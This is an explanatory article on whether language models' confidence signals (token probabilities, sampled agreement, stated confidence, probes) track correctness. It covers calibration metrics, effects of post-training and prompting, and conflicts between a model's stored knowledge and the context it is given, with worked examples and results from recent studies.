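# Whether a language model's confidence tracks its correctness, and what happens when the context contradicts what it knows

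## What confidence is in a language model and how its accuracy is measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. A model's confidence is any quantity that is supposed to show how likely an answer is to be right, such as a probability taken from the model's calculations or the words "I am 80% sure" in a reply. The accuracy of these quantities matters because a chatbot's wrong answers often read just like its right ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one of them attaches lower confidence to its errors, its users can check just the low-confidence answers, while users of the other have to check every answer or trust them all.

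Chatbots also answer questions using documents included in the prompt, and a document may contradict what the model learned in training. There are then at least two candidate answers, and "the model's confidence" could mean its confidence in any of them.

### From a prompt to an answer

The prompt first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A stack of layers transforms the tokens into long lists of numbers, and the last layer ends in one score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call this score a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by making each one positive and dividing by the total:

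p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Hungary is" as a simple case of factual recall. If the vocabulary had only three words, with logits of 5 for Budapest, 2 for Vienna and 1 for Prague, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the arithmetic is the same. The software then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

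The model learns these probabilities in training, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to make real text more probable. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that the training objective is to predict the next token, which is a different task from estimating whether a completed response is correct. Probable answers are often correct, since text that names Budapest as the capital of Hungary is far more common than text that names Vienna, but they can also be wrong.

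The word Budapest appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights. A model's stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training and can recall without help from the prompt. Its stored answer is the one it gives when asked the question with no added context.

The prompt can also contain the answer. A user may paste in an article, or the chatbot may search the web and place the results before the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The same chatbot can answer from its training data or from search results. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) gives an example from January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, the magazine *Wired* asked about it using a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2024, and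 ChatGPT replied that no capture had taken place. Two days after the attack, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly.

A conflict arises when a model's stored knowledge and the text in its prompt support different answers to the same question. Fouilhé and colleagues also use the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the men's world title from 2022 until the 2026 final, so a model that learned from text of those years is likely to have "Argentina" as its stored answer to "Who are the world champions?" If a sentence before the question reports that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, that sentence is a conflicting context, and "Spain" is the context answer.

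### Where confidence can be read

The most direct signal is token-probability confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.36 by the product and 0.6 by the geometric mean.

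The probability also depends on everything that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five models fixed and measured the answers' token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is a related measure that describes the whole distribution. It is low when a few options have nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. Both measures require access to the model's output probabilities, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface may not release (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025).

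Someone who can see a model's text but not its token probabilities can ask the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and count how often the answers agree. If eight replies in ten name Argentina, the agreement is 0.8. A confident model should give stable answers. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) run the model once with the likeliest tokens and five times with random sampling, then count how many of the six runs contain a given statement. With enough samples at the model's unaltered settings, the share of replies that name Argentina approaches the total probability of that answer over all its possible wordings, whereas a token probability covers only one wording. Measuring agreement requires several generations for every question and a rule for deciding when two replies mean the same thing. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct,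 because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Kim and Kang, using a prompt from earlier work, ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this method is practical because it needs only one reply from a closed system. But the model generates the stated number as tokens, like any other text. It assigns a probability to each candidate, such as "0.9" or "0.8", and the software picks one. No step copies the answer's token probability into the stated number, so the two can differ.

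Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add behaviour to the list: hedging, expressions of doubt and refusals to answer. People read these as signs of how confident the model is, whether or not anyone asked it for a number. Most users, and most programs that pass a model's output to another program, see only the text, so they can judge the model's confidence only from what it states and how it behaves.

The remaining signal comes from activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute while producing an answer. A researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, records the activations, and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model's answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that separated right from wrong answers on items where stated confidence was near chance. This method needs the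 most access because it uses the model's internal computations, which outsiders can normally record only for openly released models. A successful probe shows that a classifier can recover information about correctness from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information in writing its reply.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be accurate in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, perfect calibration requires that

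P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show whether a confidence of 0.8 was accurate. Measuring it in a language model also requires defining what counts as a prediction. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes next-token calibration, which concerns the probabilities of the tokens that follow in running text, from semantic calibration, which concerns answers to questions. Only semantic calibration bears on whether a user can trust an answer.

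Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the absolute confidence values. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

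ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Zero is the best score. The score depends somewhat on the number of bins (Guo and colleagues use 15, Kim and Kang use 10), and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel each other out.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

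Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability of being right. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a reader cannot tell from it alone which one is causing a poor score.

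AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence s than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s(right) > s(wrong)) + ½ · P(s(right) = s(wrong))

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write only the first term, which is enough when no two confidence scores are equal. But models that state their confidence tend to reuse a few round numbers, and ties then make up a substantial part of the total.

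Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 at 0.6, and 24 of those are right. Accuracy is 75% in the group at 0.9, a gap of 0.15, and 60% in the group at 0.6, where there is no gap. So

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09,

which looks respectable. For AUROC, pair each of the 69 right answers with each of the 31 wrong ones, which makes 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs and the lower confidence in 24 × 15 = 360. The remaining 1,059 pairs are ties. AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, not far above a coin toss. In practical terms, a user who rechecked the 40 answers at 0.6 would find 16 of the 31 errors, against the 12 or so that 40 answers picked at random would turn up.

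The table sets these scores beside three other ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| The same, with 0.9 lowered to 0.75 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for every right answer, 0.2 for every wrong one | 0.545 | 0.351 | 1.00 |

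Lowering the confidence of 0.9 to 0.75 removes all the calibration error without changing the ranking. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.69, the model's overall accuracy, improves on the original scores in both ECE and Brier score but doesn't help a user find the errors, so Wang and colleagues report AUROC alongside ECE. The last row has a very high ECE, but a user who knew to set the threshold at 0.25 could separate the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

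Temperature scaling is a common way to correct poor calibration. It divides every logit by the same number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even (T = 2 lowers Budapest from 0.936 to 0.74 in the earlier example). Engineers choose the T that makes the correct answers most probable overall on a set of questions with known answers. Scaling does not change the order of the options, so the model's top answer and accuracy stay the same.

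### Three confidences in one conflict

When a model is given only a question, it has one answer to be confident in. If the prompt also includes context that contradicts the model's stored answer, we can separately consider its confidence in the stored answer, in the context's answer, and in the final answer it gives. The final answer is usually one of the other two, but which one can vary from prompt to prompt.

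Here are some invented probabilities for the football question, first alone and then after three different texts that name Spain as champions.

| | Question alone | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina (stored answer) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Spain (context answer) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Final answer | Argentina | Spain | Argentina | Argentina |

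After text A, confidence in the final answer rises from 0.70 to 0.80, while confidence in the stored answer falls sharply. The claim that contradiction made the model more confident is therefore true only of the final answer. After text B, the model still gives its stored answer, but with much less confidence. Text C raises confidence in both Argentina and Spain, which is possible because confidence in the other answers falls. It is the only contradicting text that raises confidence in the stored answer.

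Measurements can fail to distinguish these cases. Fouilhé and colleagues track the stored answer and the context answer separately on the same prompt, which might contain the statement that London is Poland's capital, followed by a question about which city is the capital. They also report the difference between the two, but that difference alone cannot show which one changed. Another common measure is the share of questions on which a model gives its stored answer. Because this measure counts only final answers, it can stay the same while the probabilities behind them change considerably, as they do between the bare question and text B.

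A prompt can contradict a model's stored answer only if the model has one. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked who wrote certain books, without any misleading text, the smaller models of the Pythia and GPT-2 families recalled no correct answers. Those models also hardly ever gave the true author when the prompt named a false one, but this reflects missing knowledge rather than deference to the prompt. Stored knowledge can also be inconsistent. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls it an intra-memory conflict when the training data contain contradictory versions of a fact, and expects it especially for facts that change over time or that people dispute. On such questions, the stored answer may be little more than the most likely of several.

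When a text contradicts a model's stored answer, either one can be right. In the football example, the text is correct and the stored answer is out of date. Similarly, Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 kept giving the year as 2024 after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shown it current news articles. Pham Van and Tran open with a case where the text was wrong. In May 2024, a search engine's results included advice to put glue in pizza sauce because it had retrieved a joke from a forum. How strongly a text affects the model does not show which is right. Pham Van and Tran measured how far a wrong text shifted one model's next-token probabilities, and the shift was about the same size whether the model's stored answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

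The standard of correctness can vary. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) observes that the same conflict calls for the context answer if the user writes "Based on this document" and for the stored answer if the user writes "Based on your own knowledge". Grading the same replies by the other standard changes the ECE, even though the model's confidence in each reply stays the same. To separate these standards, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a test that asks each question with a right context, a wrong one, both, or one missing the needed fact. They record the stored, context and real-world answers separately, and grade the final answer against the real-world one.

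The analysis also treats π, the share of contexts that are right, as a property of the setting in which someone uses the model. Calibration depends directly on π. If a model always gives the context answer with a confidence of 0.9, its accuracy equals π and its ECE is |0.9 − π|. That error is zero in a collection where nine in ten documents are right, and 0.4 where half are.

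## How well the probability of an answer predicts whether it is right

### Why training on text tends to calibrate probabilities

Training makes real text more probable by lowering the average log loss. At each position this loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Suppose that a certain opening continues with "Budapest" in 70% of texts and with something else in the other 30%. A model that gives Budapest a probability of q has an expected loss of

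−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. In natural logarithms the loss there is 0.61, against 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the loss, so training moves q towards the actual frequency.

But that frequency is a property of the training text, which can be wrong. If 70% of the texts on a subject repeat a misconception, the model with the lowest loss assigns the misconception a probability of 0.7. Whether next-token calibration carries over to factual questions therefore depends on how often the training text answers them correctly.

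It also depends on whether the argument works for whole answers as well as single tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect that it does. If the preferred answers to which a model gives a probability of 70% are right only 60% of the time, slightly lowering the probability of all those answers would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its preferred answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that training finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. To make the adjustment, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token of the reply onwards, so it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give. Such an estimate is plausible when the question asks for a capital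 city, but much less plausible when it requires a long calculation.

### From the probability of a string to the probability of a claim

A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, while the claim that the three strings share has 0.9. The probability of a claim is a sum over its wordings:

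P(claim | question) = Σ P(wording | question), over all wordings that express the claim.

The product of token probabilities shrinks with length, so a full sentence tends to score lower than a single word even when both make the same claim. The geometric mean of the token probabilities compensates for length, but it is not the probability of any event, and nothing in the training objective makes it match accuracy.

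Nobody can list every wording, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling. They drew 50 replies to each question, used another language model or simple text matching to reduce each reply to a short answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Base models that wrote out their reasoning first were underconfident on the mathematics questions. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much smaller than its accuracy. This fits the theory, since a model working through a problem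 usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone.

Another way to handle the many possible wordings of an answer is to turn the claim into a question with a one-token answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) does this by having the model propose an answer, then showing it the question and that answer and asking whether the answer is true. The confidence, called P(True), is the probability of the token "True", usually rescaled so that the probabilities of "True" and "False" sum to 1.

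P(True) predicts correctness better than a simpler score, the probability of the answer's tokens, on some sets of questions and worse on others. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 11 models. On science questions, P(True) had the higher AUROC, 0.73 against 0.68. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, works and places, the token probability scored higher, 0.84 against 0.80.

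### What post-training changes

To make a chatbot, developers train a base model further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same log loss on example dialogues, and then apply methods that reward the replies people prefer. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that this post-training had worsened the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions.

A simple calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose that, given the model's evidence, answer A has a 0.7 probability of being right and answer B has 0.3, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model that gives A in 70% of its replies and B in 30% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A model that always gives A earns 0.7. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards putting all its probability on A, where its confidence is 1 but its accuracy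 is only 0.7.

Later work confirms the loss of calibration but disagrees about which stage of training it begins in. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version trained on preferred and rejected replies was badly miscalibrated, while the one with only supervised fine-tuning stayed closer to the base model's calibration, as their theory predicts for training with log loss. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, including supervised fine-tuning, made open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, whichever tuning dataset the developers had used. The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns answers grouped by meaning and the second concerns the probability of a multiple-choice option. Log loss also only promotes calibration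 on questions like those in the training data, and fine-tuning dialogues may not resemble exam questions.

Post-training can also make probabilities more dependent on phrasing. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) asked Llama 2 the same questions in several paraphrases. The base model was already well calibrated on single paraphrases, and combining them did little to improve its calibration. The chat version's answers varied more with the phrasing than the base model's did.

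Post-training can leave a model poorly calibrated, with probabilities that are too high, but those probabilities can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) correlated the log-probability of replies with their correctness on six benchmarks. Across the questions of a benchmark, the correlations were mostly positive for post-trained models. They were less consistent for base models, whose more probable replies were more often wrong on a test of following formatting instructions.

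It is hard to say how far any of this applies to current commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Comparing questions and comparing answers

Zenn and Geiping found positive correlations between probability and correctness across different questions, but no consistent relation among several replies to the same question. Sampling settings that produced more probable text did not reliably produce more accurate text either. Token probability can therefore help users decide which answers to check across many questions, but it is a weak basis for choosing among several answers to one question. It also predicted correctness best where models were already accurate and users need it least.

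Reasoning before answering can reverse the relationship between an answer's probability and its correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer log-probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on. One partial explanation may be that a final answer often repeats the conclusion of the text before it, so its probability is high whatever that conclusion was. That would make the probability uninformative, but it doesn't explain the reversal.

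### The same answer under different prompts

A calibration figure depends heavily on the prompt. When Kim and Kang changed the prompt but kept the answers fixed, the answers' average probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. They tested five post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (two from Mistral AI, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama 3) on four sets of questions. This gave 20 pairings of model and question set, each with 734 to 1,155 questions. The models first answered under a prompt that asked for a short guess and a probability. Kim and Kang then inserted the same answers after other prompts and calculated each answer's probability as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

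| Text before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, asking for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The answers and their correctness are the same in every row, yet the ranking goes from little better than chance to fairly good. Most of the improvement comes with the instruction to answer briefly, probably because of the splitting described above. After a bare question, a chatbot may begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is correct. Removing the request for a probability from the original prompt left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.759, but lowered the mean token probability to 0.663.

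The shift barely shows in the average ECE, which was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt. But the scores were too low on average in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and too high on average in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt gave better calibration depended on how accurate the model was. The original prompt never gave better calibration than the bare question where accuracy was below 50%.

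The choice of prompt also affected whether token probability or stated confidence looked better. Changing the prompt shifted the difference in ECE between the two by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average difference itself (0.304), and changed which signal was better in 8 combinations. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters. It was about half as large in base models, though many of their replies were unusable because they didn't follow the requested format. With multiple-choice questions, the shift was small for four of the five models, as one would expect when the answer is a single letter with few alternative wordings.

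A reported ECE therefore depends on the prompt, the way token probabilities are combined and the rule for marking answers, as well as on the model. Corrections also don't transfer freely between prompts. When Kim and Kang fitted correction curves to the scores from one prompt and applied them to the other, the Brier score was worse in all 20 combinations than with a curve fitted to the right prompt, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average. A company that wants its chatbot to withhold answers below some confidence has to set the threshold under the prompt the chatbot will use. The study covers short English answers given without prior reasoning, so the size of the effect for longer replies is unknown.

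### Which scores survive rewording

Xia and colleagues changed only the wording of the instruction, from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question" and similar variants, and confidence in the same answer hardly changed for most of ten estimators. All ten of their prompts asked for the answer and nothing else, which may explain the apparent conflict with Kim and Kang, whose largest shift came from adding an instruction of that kind. Together, the results suggest that token probabilities stay stable when the instruction is reworded with synonyms but shift when the prompt requests a different kind of reply.

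Xia and colleagues also measured what happens when the answer changes. They drew ten replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. *Stability* is high if replies with the same meaning get the same confidence, and *sensitivity* is high if replies with different meanings get different confidence. These are the averages over 11 models on PopQA:

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Robustness to rewording | Stability | Sensitivity |
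|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last estimator has by far the lowest ECE of the four, but it gives every answer to a question the same confidence, because it makes its estimate before there is an answer. A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how such an estimator can still score well. Each of 100,000 questions had a random difficulty, which set the probability that each of its ten answers was right. A score that reported only the difficulty reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. That score would help decide which questions to pass to an expert, but it couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question. Neither ECE nor an AUROC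 pooled over questions can show whether a score distinguishes between answers to the same question.

High robustness isn't always good. Rescaling the token probabilities with a fitted curve raised robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 but cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04, as would happen if the curve squeezed all the scores into a narrower range.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Xia and colleagues left out methods based on repeated sampling, because their own measures already need several replies. The best known of these methods is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar developed from 2023 onwards. It applies the entropy formula to meanings, in the steps that *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out:

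1. Sample k replies to the same question with random sampling switched on.
2. Use a second, smaller model to judge for each pair whether the first reply entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is, and whether the second entails the first.
3. Put two replies in the same group if the entailment holds in both directions.
4. Take each group's share of the replies as its probability and compute the entropy H. Dividing by log k gives a score between 0 and 1.

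Say that ten replies to "What is the capital of Australia?" are "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It's Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once. Counted as strings, there are six different replies, and the normalised entropy is 0.74. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. Then

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90,

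and dividing by log 10 gives 0.39. The simpler agreement score is the share of the largest group, 0.6. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the other four replies are divided. The grouping can go wrong, however. "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra" but not the reverse, so the strict rule would separate two replies that give the same answer.

Sampling can reveal uncertainty that a token probability misses. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, but gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. If D had nearly all the probability, five samples under the same conditions would almost certainly all be D. The two measurements must have used different prompts or settings, so the example is partly another case of confidence changing with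 how it is measured.

Agreement predicts correctness, but only weakly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark it tested, but no correlation was above 0.6.

### Errors that a model repeats

Entropy measures variation, so it cannot flag an error that appears in every sample. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues studied such errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely reply is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that reply. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions, first when the wrong answers include only self-consistent errors and then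 when they include only the other errors.

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

The first row follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors are unanimous, so their entropy is about zero. No right answer can score as more certain, and any variation among the right answers pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't require token probability and P(True) to do worse, yet both did. In two model families, larger models made fewer of the other errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models grow.

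Misconceptions in the training text are one probable source of confident errors, because a model can match how often a false statement appears in that text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and an AUROC of just 0.58.

A different model can help reveal errors, because it often makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model repeated an error. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, by contrast, turning on reasoning in the same model raised the chance that two wrong answers to a question would match, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and on that set majority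 voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy with or without reasoning. But on the questions that a reasoning model still gets wrong, its samples disagree less, so a user who relies on disagreement to detect errors gets less warning.

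## What a model's stated confidence measures

A model can state its confidence in the same reply as its answer. Researchers often ask for the confidence rating in a second prompt instead, which includes the question and the model's answer. Either way, the model generates the number as text after the answer. How good the estimate is depends on what the network has computed about the answer by the time it writes the number.

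### How the rating takes shape

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces this computation, mainly in Gemma 3, Google's open model with 27 billion parameters. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's short answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer with phrases such as "Almost certain", and finally a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The ratings were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

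The model could produce such a rating in two ways. It might assess the answer only at the colon, after processing the request for a rating, or it might assess the answer while processing it, store the result and retrieve it at the colon. We can test which happens because no position in the text can use information from later positions, so activations at the line break cannot depend on the instructions that follow it. If those activations already contain an estimate that affects the rating, the model formed that estimate before the request.

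To find out, the researchers changed the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In one method, called steering, they took the average difference in activations between answers with high and low ratings and added it while the model processed another question. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering one token after the line break had no effect.

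They also replaced the answer's tokens with averaged values, which lowered the ratings to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer recovered part of the original rating. Restoring them at the colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in later layers, which is unsurprising because the colon's activations feed directly into the output.

The activations at the line break carried information about confidence, not just a copy of the answer. When the researchers moved activations from a low-rated answer to a high-rated answer to a different question, the second answer's rating fell. Moving activations from a high-rated answer to a low-rated one raised the rating. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings didn't produce these shifts.

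The last set of interventions cut the connections that carry information from one position to another. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control cut did. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit, cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. This layer order is consistent with information moving from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

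These results support the idea that the model stores a confidence estimate and retrieves it later, but each cut left most ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, probably because the information also travelled through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored estimate the dominant pathway but do not rule out others. They found a similar pattern with numerical ratings, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in a smaller Qwen model. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, disrupting the position after the answer had little effect by itself, because the reasoning text held much of the same information.

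The stored estimate differs from the answer's token probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering the position from which the model generates its first answer token did not change the rating. The researchers conclude that the rating reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings were slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers than the answer's average token log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Much of the variation in the ratings that token probability doesn't explain may have little to do with correctness.

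### Commitment and correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence rating predicts what the model will do with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The design comes from experiments in which a rodent chooses left or right according to a mixture of smells, then either waits for a reward or leaves to start a new trial. The language model first answers a question and, in a separate call, rates its confidence in the answer. Neither prompt mentions the option to withhold the answer. Later, the model sees the question and its answer again and chooses either to show the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain by replying "I don't know".

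Four of the eight set-ups answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Each answered factual questions from SimpleQA, recast as multiple choice with four options, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro with ten options, giving eight combinations of model and question set. Each model rated its confidence in its answers on a scale of ten labelled steps and, separately, from 0 to 100. The study compared these ratings with the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, which was fitted on other questions.

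These token probabilities separated right from wrong answers at AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence managed 0.51 to 0.68. It was better at predicting abstention, which the study expresses as a decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model later shows had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen answer it later withholds. If this is higher than the AUROC for correctness, the rating predicts whether the model will show an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

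| Signal | Range of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, labelled scale | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the numerical scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where over 98% of ratings were 100.

In every combination, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The abstention prompt included instructions to be cautious and a warning that some questions had no correct option, which might have affected the result. With a neutral prompt that omitted this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence were still larger than those for token probability.

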